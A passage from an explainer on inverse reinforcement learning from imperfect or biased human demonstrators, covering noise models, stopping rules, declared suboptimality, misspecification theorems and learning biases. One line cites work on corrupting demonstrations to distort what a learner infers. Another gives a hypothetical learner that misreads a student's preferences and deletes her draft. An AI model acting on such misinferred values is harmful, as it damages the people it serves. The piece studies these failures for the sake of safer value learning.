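Switching to another standard method doesn't help. Melo, Lopes and Ferreira (2010) proved in *Analysis of inverse reinforcement learning with perturbed demonstrations* that Bayesian IRL and policy matching have the same set of reward solutions. Brown and Niekum use this result to extend their proof to policy matching. The third method they cover, maximum-likelihood IRL, has the same likelihood function as Bayesian IRL. Larian and colleagues (2026) take the same limit to turn comparisons, corrections and emergency stops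 into inequalities.

Brown and Niekum set $\beta$ to 100 in their experiments, which is finite but so high that the simulated teacher never made a mistake. The good results on grid worlds are therefore not evidence about teachers who make mistakes.

### A wrong turn in the six-cell grid

In the six-cell grid, the correct rewards satisfy $w_0 \le 0$ and $w_1 \le 2.539\,w_0$, where $w_0$ is the weight of a white cell and $w_1$ the weight of the grey one. Suppose the teacher gives two single-step demonstrations. In the bottom left she goes up to the exit, which correctly supplies the first inequality. In the top right she means to go down, but slips and goes left into the grey cell. The learner compares left with down and gets the second inequality backwards:

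$$w_1 \ge 2.539\, w_0.$$

The first inequality allows 180° of directions, and the correct rewards occupy 21.5° of them. The learner keeps the remaining 158.5° wedge. The true weights are outside this wedge, and every reward inside it sends the robot into the grey cell. The learner has no evidence of an error, because the two demonstrations are consistent with each other.

Suppose that after the slip she goes on to show the rest of the route. From the grey cell she correctly heads for the exit, which adds the constraint $w_1 \le 0.1\,w_0$ and narrows the wedge to 62.8°. The learner is now more certain, but the true reward is still outside the wedge.

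The same thing happens with any number of weights. Suppose a lesson supplies the constraints $n_i \cdot w \ge 0$ and none of them is redundant. Then for each constraint $j$, some reward $w$ satisfies all the others but has $n_j \cdot w < 0$, since otherwise the others would imply constraint $j$. That reward satisfies the list with constraint $j$ reversed, so reversing one constraint never rules out every reward. If a reward $u$ satisfies the original constraints strictly, adding a little of $u$ to $w$ gives a reward that satisfies all the others strictly and still violates constraint $j$. The rewards that fit the reversed list therefore form a full-dimensional cone, and the learner sees no contradiction.

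Reversing a redundant constraint instead collapses the cone to something flat. The other constraints already imply $n_j \cdot w \ge 0$, so only rewards with $n_j \cdot w = 0$ can survive the reversal. A learner can check for this collapse, so the redundant constraints that the set-cover algorithm discards would have helped it detect a teacher's mistakes.

A real slip can do more than reverse one inequality, because the learner compares the demonstrated action with every alternative. Suppose the teacher walks into the wall in the bottom left when she should have gone up. This is worse than going up but better than going right, away from the exit. Comparing it with going up gives $w_0 \ge 0$, and comparing it with going right gives $w_0 \le 0$, so $w_0 = 0$. If her demonstration in the top right is correct, the only nonzero rewards left are multiples of (0, −1), which give a robot no reason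 to reach the exit. In this case the learner could detect that something is wrong, if someone has programmed it to check whether the rewards have collapsed to a single direction.

### The price of brevity

Brown and Niekum's lessons for 9×9 grids averaged about 17 state-action pairs. If the teacher gets each pair wrong with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake is

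$$1 - 0.95^{17} \approx 58\%.$$

For a learner that assumes no errors, this is also the chance that it excludes the true reward.

Real error rates may be higher. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) asked 11 people to teach a simulated robot through an online interface. On average, 14% of their demonstrations were suboptimal in a grid world and 8% in a driving task, even though participants had written down the reward weights themselves in the driving task.

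One remedy is to show each pair several times and have the learner accept the majority answer. With three showings and a 5% error rate, the majority is wrong with probability $3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$. The table gives the chance that the learner still gets at least one of the 17 pairs wrong.

| Error rate | Each pair once (17 in all) | Three times (51) | Five times (85) |
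|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 12% | 2% |
| 8% | 76% | 27% | 7% |
| 14% | 92% | 61% | 31% |

These figures are slightly pessimistic, because two wrong showings may disagree, and the learner could then ask again. But at the error rate that Trinh and colleagues observed in the grid world, even five showings of each pair leave almost a one-in-three chance of a false constraint. Five showings also make the lesson longer than the 67 pairs that the set-cover algorithm needed when Brown and Niekum left the redundant constraints in.

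A longer lesson does not by itself protect the learner from mistakes. At a 5% error rate, a lesson of 67 pairs contains at least one mistake 97% of the time, so a learner that assumes every pair is correct is even more likely to rule out the true reward function than it would be with a shorter lesson. The extra pairs help only if the learner checks them against one another.

Assuming a uniform error rate also makes short lessons look better than they are. Under the Boltzmann model, people err most often where the best action is only slightly better than another, and demonstrations in those places limit the weights most tightly. Suppose the true weights in the six-cell grid are (−1, −3) and $\beta$ is 5. The teacher then takes a wrong action 3% of the time in the bottom left, where the exit is next to her, but 19% of the time in the top right, where an efficient lesson starts.

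Majority voting assumes that errors are independent. If the teacher has a habit of cutting that corner, three showings will mostly repeat the mistake. Mistakes can also be deliberate. *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025) studies how corrupted examples can distort what a learner infers.

### A learner that expects some noise

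With a finite $\beta$, a wrong action counts against the true reward without eliminating it. The true weights here are (−1, −3), while rival weights of (−1, −2) favour the short cut through the grey cell. At $\beta = 5$, one wrong turn in the top right favours the rival by 8.4 to 1. Two correct demonstrations from the same place then put the true weights ahead by about 14 to 1. At Brown and Niekum's setting of $\beta = 100$, the same wrong turn favours the rival by about $10^{18}$ to 1, which is close to the certainty that their proof assumes.

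Softer constraints take more examples to teach. In the table below, the learner starts with even odds between these two rewards and knows the teacher's true $\beta$. The last column is a rough figure based on the average evidence in one demonstration from the top right, counting wrong demonstrations as well as right ones.

| $\beta$ | Teacher's action is correct | One correct demonstration favours the truth by | Demonstrations needed for 20 to 1 |
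|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 1.6 to 1 | About 50 |
| 5 | 81% | 10.8 to 1 | About 2 |
| Infinite | 100% | Certainty | 1 |

So the lesson stays fairly short if the teacher is moderately careful, but becomes long if the teacher is erratic. It also can never be complete. The set-cover algorithm can mark a constraint as covered once a demonstration has supplied it, but a noisy demonstration only makes the constraint more probable.

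Noise has one surprising benefit. Under the Boltzmann model,

$$\ln \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(b \mid s)} = \beta\,\big(Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{*}(s,b)\big),$$

so the frequency of a mistake reveals how much it loses. In 100 demonstrations from the top right at $\beta = 5$, the teacher would go down about 81 times and left about 10 times. Dividing $\ln(81/10)$ by 5 gives a difference of 0.42 between the two routes. With the white weight fixed at −1, this puts the grey weight at −3.0, with a standard error of about 0.07. A perfect teacher in the same grid could show only that it is at most −2.54. But this takes 100 showings of one choice, and it works only if the learner knows $\beta$ and the mistakes really follow the formula.

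### Knowing when to stop

If no lesson is ever complete, a robot needs another way to tell when it has seen enough demonstrations. In a separate paper on learning from demonstration, Brown and Niekum list this among three safety problems for robots that people teach. Trinh and colleagues' method lets the robot judge this for itself, without assuming that the demonstrations are especially informative.

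They measure how well a robot's policy does under a reward $R$ by its normalised regret:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, R) = \frac{V^{*}_R - V^{\pi}_R}{V^{*}_R - V^{\text{random}}_R}.$$

A value of 0 means the policy is as good as the best one, and a value of 1 means it is no better than acting at random. Dividing this way removes the units of reward, so a person can ask for "at most 10%" without knowing what a point of reward is worth.

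The robot can't compute its regret under the true reward, so it uses Bayesian IRL with a finite $\beta$ to draw many rewards from its posterior. It stops asking for demonstrations when the 95th percentile of its regret under these sampled rewards falls below the chosen threshold. A small sample could underestimate that percentile by chance, so the robot uses a slightly higher value from the sample. With 59 samples, for example, it has to use the highest regret, because the chance that all 59 fall below the true 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%.

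In 5×5 grids with four features, this bound came close to zero after five or six correct demonstrations. Older methods gave guarantees that hold for any pattern of behaviour and were far too conservative to use. Trinh and colleagues calculated that a bound from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 work would require 1,624,056 demonstrations to certify a regret of 10% on such grids.

They then replaced some of the correct demonstrations with wrong ones. The robot's judgement of whether it had seen enough remained over 95% accurate until around 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Stopping too soon is the more dangerous error, and its rate stayed below 5% only until about 20% were suboptimal. The participants' error rates of 14% and 8% are within both limits.

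With those participants, the robot stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the grid's states and 25% of the driving task's. A simpler rule, which stops once the robot's policy has not changed for three demonstrations in a row, needed demonstrations in 45% and 69% of them. Participants rated how well the final policy matched their intentions at 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.5 and 3.0 under the simpler rule. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant.

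This is more useful for safety than a short lesson, because a robot that can tell it hasn't learned enough can ask for help before it acts. But how far its confidence can be trusted depends on its noise model. If $\beta$ is set too high, the robot treats the person's mistakes as preferences, becomes certain too quickly and stops. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating how error-prone the person is in a calibration stage before the lesson. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) estimates each demonstrator's skill from the demonstrations, so nobody has to rank the demonstrators in advance.

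### Learning when every demonstrator is imperfect

A different approach, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), keeps the inequalities but loosens them. It assumes that someone can state an upper bound on how much reward each demonstrator's behaviour loses. The learner then keeps every reward function consistent with all the stated bounds.

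They describe behaviour by its occupancy measure $d$, which gives the share of discounted time that a demonstrator spends on each state-action pair. The total reward is then $r \cdot d$, and the loss of a demonstrator under a reward $r$ is

$$\text{SubOpt}(r, d) = \max_{d'} r \cdot d' - r \cdot d,$$

where $d'$ ranges over all possible behaviour. To fix the units, they require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1. If demonstrator $k$ has occupancy $d_k$ and declared level $\epsilon_k$, the set of rewards that remain possible is

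$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \{\, r : \text{SubOpt}(r, d_k) \le \epsilon_k \ \text{for every } k \,\}.$$

With $\epsilon_k = 0$, this is the old requirement that the demonstrated behaviour be optimal. A positive level moves each boundary outward.

The same idea works for a single choice in the six-cell grid. With true weights of (−1, −3), the wrong turn into the grey cell loses 0.415. Suppose the teacher makes that turn and declares that she loses at most 0.5 there. With the white weight fixed at −1, the learner infers that the grey weight is at least −3.09, which is consistent with the true value of −3. A second teacher who correctly goes round the grey cell shows that its weight is at most −2.54. Together, the two choices confine the grey weight to a narrow range, and the mistake provides the lower limit.

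Kim and colleagues prove several results about the set $\mathcal{R}(D)$, all on the assumption that no declared level is too low. A new demonstrator with occupancy $d'$ and level $\epsilon'$ can never enlarge the set, and makes it strictly smaller exactly when

$$\epsilon' < \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}(D)} \text{SubOpt}(r, d').$$

In words, some reward that was still possible must make the newcomer look worse than the declaration allows.

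Two further theorems limit how wrong the surviving rewards can be. Write $d^{*}$ for the truly optimal behaviour, which nobody demonstrates, and call the largest loss that any surviving reward assigns to it the gap. The first theorem says that

$$\text{Gap} \le \min_{(d,\epsilon)} \big\{ \lVert d - d^{*} \rVert_1 + \epsilon \big\},$$

where the minimum runs over all weighted averages of the demonstrators and their levels. If some mixture of demonstrators is within 0.1 of optimal behaviour and its average declared level is 0.05, the gap is at most 0.15. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since it needs people who are collectively close to optimal.

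The other theorem doesn't need anyone close to optimal. Take any false reward $\tilde r$ that assigns $d^{*}$ a loss of more than $\delta$. Suppose there is a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$ under which $d^{*}$ is optimal, with two properties. Under $r'$, the demonstrator's loss is within $\delta$ of the declared level. And moving from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ raises the value of $d^{*}$ by more than it raises the value of $d_k$. Then

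$$\text{SubOpt}(\tilde r, d_k) = \underbrace{\text{SubOpt}(\tilde r, d^{*})}_{>\,\delta} + \underbrace{(\tilde r - r') \cdot (d^{*} - d_k)}_{>\,0} + \underbrace{\text{SubOpt}(r', d_k)}_{\ge\, \epsilon_k - \delta} > \epsilon_k,$$

so demonstrator $k$ rules out $\tilde r$. If every such false reward meets a demonstrator of this kind, the gap is at most $\delta$. Each person can be poor overall, as long as their weaknesses differ and the declarations are accurate.

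Likelihood methods can fail on data that Kim and colleagues' method handles. Suppose demonstrators choose between two actions. One good demonstrator, with a declared level of 0.01, picks the better action 99% of the time, and two bad ones, with a declared level of 1, always pick the worse action. A level of 1 rules out no reward functions, so Kim and colleagues' method ignores the two bad demonstrators. The reward functions it keeps rate the worse action at most about 0.01 above the better one. A maximum-entropy learner with $\beta = 1$ for everyone weights all three demonstrators equally and rates the worse action 0.71 higher. Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this result in which $\beta$ depends on the declared level, but it doesn't cover methods that estimate each person's skill from the data.

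They tested the method on 20×20 grids with 20 hidden portals that could shorten a journey. In one case, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew them all and behaved optimally. In the harder case, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others', so none came close to optimal. The table gives the loss that the learned reward assigned to optimal behaviour, averaged over 20 random maps.

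| Case | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing skill | Declared levels | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Declared levels | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The third row matters most because the learner pieced together a nearly correct reward from 20 people who were each wrong about most of the map. But the measure is lenient, since a constant reward would score a perfect 0 while teaching the robot nothing. Kim and colleagues deal with this by choosing the remaining reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline known to be bad, such as random behaviour.

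Their second test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that take one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "power". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever another was needed. After training, the model had to score a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its fitting the combined data of demonstrators who were mostly wrong. However, the comparison was uneven because the bad baseline they gave their own method consisted of answers with the placeholder in every position, which in effect showed it what the mistakes look like.

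The outcome depends on the levels the teacher declares. In the six-cell grid, if the teacher declares a loss of at most 0.3 for a mistake that actually lost 0.415, the learner concludes that the grey weight is between −2.87 and −2.54, which excludes the true value of −3. The learner cannot detect the error by finding that no reward fits, because a constant reward satisfies every declaration. Setting the levels generously high avoids this error but weakens the result, because the stronger theorem needs nearly exact levels.

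Few people could supply such numbers. The mug owner may know that her son carries drinks carelessly, but not how much reward he loses on a scale where all rewards sum to 1. When the levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with mild levels and gradually tightening them while checking the learner's performance on validation data. Someone then has to recognise good performance without having seen an optimal demonstration, and notice when the levels have become too strict.

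## What happens when people err systematically

Showing a choice several times protects a learner from independent slips, which rarely all favor the same option, but not from a bias, which pushes the same way every time. Suppose the mug owner prefers lunch at a vegetarian café but gives in to the doughnut shop on the way nine times in ten. A Boltzmann-rational learner with $\beta = 1$ converts these frequencies into values and concludes that she likes doughnuts better, by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. More data only makes the learner surer of this wrong conclusion. The standard error falls from about 0.33 after 100 lunches to about 0.03 after 10,000, but the estimate stays at 2.2, which has the wrong sign.

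### Temptation, missing information and long plans

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong. They propose building the bias into the model, using hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$, \$100 now beats \$110 tomorrow, which is discounted to \$55. But \$110 in 31 days beats \$100 in 30 days, by \$3.44 to \$3.23. Someone who discounts this way plans to wait for the \$110, then changes their mind on day 30 and takes the \$100.

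A naive person doesn't foresee that temptation will reverse her preferences. She takes the shortest route to the café, comes to a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A learner that doesn't account for temptation would infer that the first person likes doughnuts and the second likes walking.

In one test, a simulated person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A learner without a model of temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues built a learner that models preferences and biases together. It slightly favored the café, with a 59% probability that the person prefers it, even though the person chose doughnuts more often. People reason similarly. When 120 participants saw the two routes, after earlier trips that suggested a liking for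 the café, they rated giving in to temptation and avoiding temptation as the most plausible explanations.

Procrastination shows how confident a learner can become before it discovers its mistake. In an Alignment Forum post, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never. Hyperbolic discounting explains the delay. Suppose the work costs her 1, finishing is worth 2.5, and the reward arrives a day after she works. With a discount rate of $k = 1$, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. So she puts it off, and the next day she makes the same calculation. On the last day her only alternative is to get nothing, so she works.

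Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on this case. After six days, the one that allowed only for random noise was very confident that Alice didn't care about the task. When she finished the task, that learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. The learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

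A learner can mistake errors caused by missing information for preferences. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. A person who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, have picked up the wrong packet, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about her preferences.

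The learner can also be wrong about which actions were possible. Suppose a chair blocks the way across the rug, the robot doesn't notice it, and the mug owner walks round the rug empty-handed. The robot compares her route with a crossing she couldn't have made. Going round takes 3.44 discounted units of time and crossing takes 1.9, so it infers $w_{\text{time}} \ge 0$, meaning she doesn't mind delays and may even enjoy them. The robot will see the same evidence every day until someone moves the chair. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies such errors, some of which can be catastrophic.

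Long plans make a wrong model hard to detect. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with her real goal could be right every time, but two small errors about how the work leads to the goal would lower its accuracy to 98%. A developer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would pick the one that is wrong about what she wants. Better data would help, but most records of behaviour are short snapshots of many people. Where companies do follow one person for years, they mostly see what she does online, so they might have a record of every evening she spent reading course notes but none of the exam.

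### How much error a learner can tolerate

Any model of people will be wrong somewhere. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors a learner can survive. They treat a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Let $f$ be the learner's model and $g$ the way the person really behaves. A person with true reward $R^*$ follows the policy $g(R^*)$, and a learner with unlimited data settles on some reward $R_h$ that explains it:

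$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if every such $R_h$ is close enough to $R^*$ and two further conditions hold. The learner must also get close enough when the person behaves exactly as $f$ predicts, which rules out lucky successes. To avoid undefined cases, the person must never follow a policy that is impossible under $f$.

"Close enough" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

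| Learner's model | Errors it tolerates if the best policies must match | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | None | None, and it can fail even when the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any pattern of mistakes, provided the best action in each state is still the most likely one | Only a wrong value of $\beta$ |

The top row holds because an error-free learner treats the actions it observes as the best ones. If the person's behaviour departs from the true list of best actions, the learner gets the best policies wrong. It can't recover the whole ranking of policies because many rewards share a best policy but rank the other policies differently.

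The Boltzmann model does much better in the middle column. There, the person has to choose the best action more often than any other, a condition the doughnut habit breaks. Their mistakes don't have to follow the Boltzmann formula, and some can be far more common than others. In the last column, the frequencies of mistakes do have to follow the formula, because the learner uses them to infer how strong the person's preferences are.

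Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function, even when only the best policies have to match. But the 2023 analysis counts any difference in the best policies, however slight, as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how much two rewards differ. The distance between them is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order, 1 if the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated.

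### Washing the mugs

Suppose that each night the mug owner can go straight to bed, which is worth 0, or wash the mugs first. Washing has an immediate reward of −9 and gives her a clean kitchen at the next step, which is worth 10. On reflection she would discount the next step by 0.91, which makes washing worth −9 + 9.1 = 0.1. In the evening she is slightly short-sighted and acts as if the discount factor were 0.89, so washing seems to be worth −0.1. With $\beta = 1$, she washes the mugs on 47.5% of nights, instead of the 52.5% she would without the bias.

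The learner knows $\beta$ and the penalty for washing, assumes a discount factor of 0.91, and has to estimate what a clean kitchen is worth to her. From her behaviour it calculates that washing is worth −0.1 overall, so the clean kitchen must be worth (9 − 0.1)/0.91 = 9.78. By this reward, leaving the mugs is better than washing them. A shift of five percentage points in her behaviour was enough to make the learner rank the only two options the wrong way round, so the distance from the true reward is 1, the largest possible.

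Any chore whose effort is between 89% and 91% of its benefit gives the same result. If she were less short-sighted, the range would be narrower, but it would never be empty. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for every environment in which actions make a difference. If the person's discount factor differs at all from the one the learner assumes, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5. They prove this by shifting reward between earlier and later steps so that the changes cancel out under one discount factor but not the other.

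False beliefs about the world cause the same trouble. Suppose someone believes the floor is so slippery that a step to the right is equally likely to take her straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. She expects an average of 1 from both, so she would be equally willing to step right under either, and a learner can't tell them apart by watching her take that step. On a floor that isn't slippery, stepping right earns 1 under the first reward but −1 under the second.

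Skalse and Abate also show that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann one, is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy. Someone who barely prefers one of two options picks each about half the time, and would still do so if her preference were reversed. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't solve the problem, because large ones can nearly cancel, as the 9 and the 9.1 do here.

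These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. Restricting the rewards the learner considers can remove the bad pairs. For instance, if only one transition in the environment has a nonzero reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best. But using such a restriction requires knowing that the true reward satisfies it.

The mug example is more worrying for teaching than its stakes suggest, because an efficient lesson uses choices where two options are nearly balanced, and a slight bias can reverse those choices. If the owner leaves the mugs as a lesson for a learner that assumes she makes no errors, the learner concludes that a clean kitchen is worth at most 9/0.91 = 9.89 and permanently rules out the true value of 10. She could safely demonstrate a chore that cost 5, since her bias is far too small to stop her doing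 it, but that would show only that a clean kitchen is worth at least 5.49.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they began with a pessimistic theorem. For tasks with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the learner's model in every state, but who still misleads the learner about the reward by a large margin. This person overvalues tiny ranges of actions around exactly those that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person very unlikely, and they seem to be right.

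Their main theorem covers better-behaved cases. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the ones the learner infers. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

where $D$ is the error in the human model. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the ones the model predicts, averaged over the states she visits, and it is zero when the two match. The constant $c$ measures how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the parameters move away from the best ones.

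With plenty of data, the learner picks the parameters that fit best. Parameters at a distance $x$ from those fit worse by at least $cx^2/2$. The true parameters can fit worse than the best ones by at most $D$, the error in the human model, because no model predicts a person better than her own choice probabilities do. So if the true parameters are at distance $x$, $cx^2/2$ is at most $D$. Because this bounds the squared distance, a modeller has to cut $D$ to a quarter to halve the bound on the error in the reward.

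The theorem's bound matches the actual squared error in the mugs example. The divergence between washing on 47.5% of nights and on 52.5% is about 0.005, and $c$ is about 0.21 for values near these, so the bound on the squared error is 0.048. The actual error was 10 − 9.78 = 0.22, and its square is also 0.048. Hong and colleagues would call this a 2% error in the value of a clean kitchen, while Skalse and Abate would call it a complete reversal, and both would be right.

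The two results rest on different assumptions:

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases count | Every reward the learner allows, so one bad pair breaks the guarantee | The true reward, averaged over possible sets of data |
| Can several rewards fit the data equally well? | Yes | No |
| How behaviour depends on the reward | Almost any model | Strongly log-concave, which keeps $c$ above zero |
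| How to measure the error | By how the rewards rank policies | By the distance between parameters |

The second row matters most for learning values. In the mug example, the learner knew the penalty for washing. Without that knowledge, it could explain the same behaviour by assuming that washing has no penalty and a clean kitchen is slightly unpleasant, with a reward of −0.11. The bound doesn't apply then, because more than one reward fits the data. Hong and colleagues set this ambiguity aside as a separate problem, but it arises in nearly every real task.

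Log-concavity can fail too. It roughly means that if a higher reward parameter makes an action less attractive, a still higher one can't make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a nine-cell grid, where moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. They warn that anyone who trusts the bound when this condition fails could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

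On the last row, Skalse and Abate object that rewards can be close in parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders, as they do for the mugs. But a robot that values the clean kitchen at 9.78 chooses wrongly only on chores with a penalty between 8.9 and 9.1, and loses at most 0.2 each time. Parameter distance reflects this small loss better than the ranking does. But it would be a poor guide in a task that magnified the small difference in parameters, and Hong and colleagues concede that such tasks exist.

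Their experiments give the hopeful view limited support. On three small grids, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about nearby rewards. Small errors in the learner's model of them led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The researchers also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players and mixed it into the learner's model in growing proportions. The inferred reward improved steadily as the model came closer to the players' behaviour.

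In each of these tests the learner had to find a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The human model also improved by moving straight toward the recorded behaviour, and real research on human decisions can't be relied on to improve models so directly. The experiments are good evidence that small modelling errors don't make learners fail completely. They are much weaker evidence about rewards with dozens of features, where errors in one weight can make up for errors in another.

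### What a correct model of bias can add

Chan and colleagues studied when a biased person's behaviour reveals more about her reward than a rational person's does. They altered one part at a time of the equation that defines optimal planning. For example, one change makes the simulated person overestimate her control over chance events, another makes her optimistic, and a third makes her short-sighted. The learner knew exactly which change they had made. They ran each version on 20 random environments with ten states and 64 possible rewards. For every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses, some strength of the bias let the learner identify the reward better than rational behaviour did.

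A driving simulation shows why. A car is behind a slower one and can merge into the next lane. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whatever her reward is. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if she cares a lot about it, so her behaviour depends on her reward.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss of the learner's belief (1.386 means it learned nothing) | Similarity of inferred to true weights (1 is perfect) |
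|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The learner learned almost nothing from the best planner. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks, rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while some irrational behaviour identifies it completely. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. Like teaching, this gives up some performance to make the demonstration more informative, but it would be dangerous when the task is driving on real roads.

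*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) found a related benefit in one-off yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where the person trades one type of mistake against another. For example, a doctor reveals how she weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment only when she is unsure of the diagnosis. The more uncertain the decisions are, the easier the trade-off is to identify, and with enough uncertainty it can be identified even for people who decide suboptimally.

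All these gains depend on how the learner models the person. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the damage was far larger than the differences between one bias and another. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider the larger one. The learner assumes she considered both, so it infers that the small reward is nearly as good.

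But the model doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. A learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness also did better than one that ignored short-sightedness. So a rough account of the main biases may prevent most of the harm, although the learner needs a precise one to do better than it would with a rational person. In the mug example, a learner that knew the owner's evening discount factor was 0.89 would recover the value of 10 exactly.

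### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a full list of human biases, and assuming the wrong one can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that explains her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that she can do it again.

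Their alternative was to have a neural network learn how the person plans. The network takes a map and a reward as input and produces a policy, and training adjusts it until its policies match the person's. The researchers can then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the network reproduces what the person did on a new map.

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues add some. Both versions of their method assume that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. In one version, the learner first learns the person's planning from some tasks whose rewards it already knows. The other version has no known rewards. It starts by assuming that the person is close to optimal, then learns the planning and the rewards together. This assumption excludes the absurd explanation that the person is trying to do as badly as possible.

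The simulated people moved around small maps with good and bad locations, where any step could take them in an unintended direction. They included naive and sophisticated procrastinators, people who were over- or underconfident about where a step would lead, and people who planned only a few steps ahead.

Learning the bias sometimes gave a better reward than assuming the wrong bias, and the version that assumed near-optimal behaviour was more reliable across different kinds of people. But even when the learner knew some of the rewards, the gain was small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network that only approximates one. A slightly wrong model with exact planning therefore did better than a flexible model with approximate planning.

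That loss comes from the network rather than the idea, so the 2019 result is weak evidence about what much stronger networks could do now. But a better planner would still need the assumptions. The first version needs tasks where somebody already knows what the person wants, which is realistic for games and errands. The second assumes that people are close to optimal, which is doubtful in the areas where their biases are strongest. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about bias.

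### People who are still finding out what works

Some systematic errors fade as people learn what they like. Someone new to a film service might try westerns and musicals before discovering that she likes thrillers, so her early choices are a poor guide to her taste. Observing more choices does help in this case, because later ones correct the impression given by earlier ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analysed how much an observer can infer about such a person's taste from seeing what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

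The first model's only assumption is that the person's average regret shrinks to zero over time. Regret is the reward she would have earned by always making the best choice, minus what she did earn. To find her best action, an observer can simply guess that it is her latest choice. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than her total regret, so its average loss also shrinks to zero. In tasks with several states, the observer applies this rule to each state separately.

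The learner can't find out how strong the person's preferences are. Someone who watches a thriller every night may find everything else worthless, or may like all genres equally and have settled on one. She behaves the same way and has no regret in either case, so no algorithm can tell which is true, however long it watches. This is a serious gap for a robot that has to weigh spills against delays.

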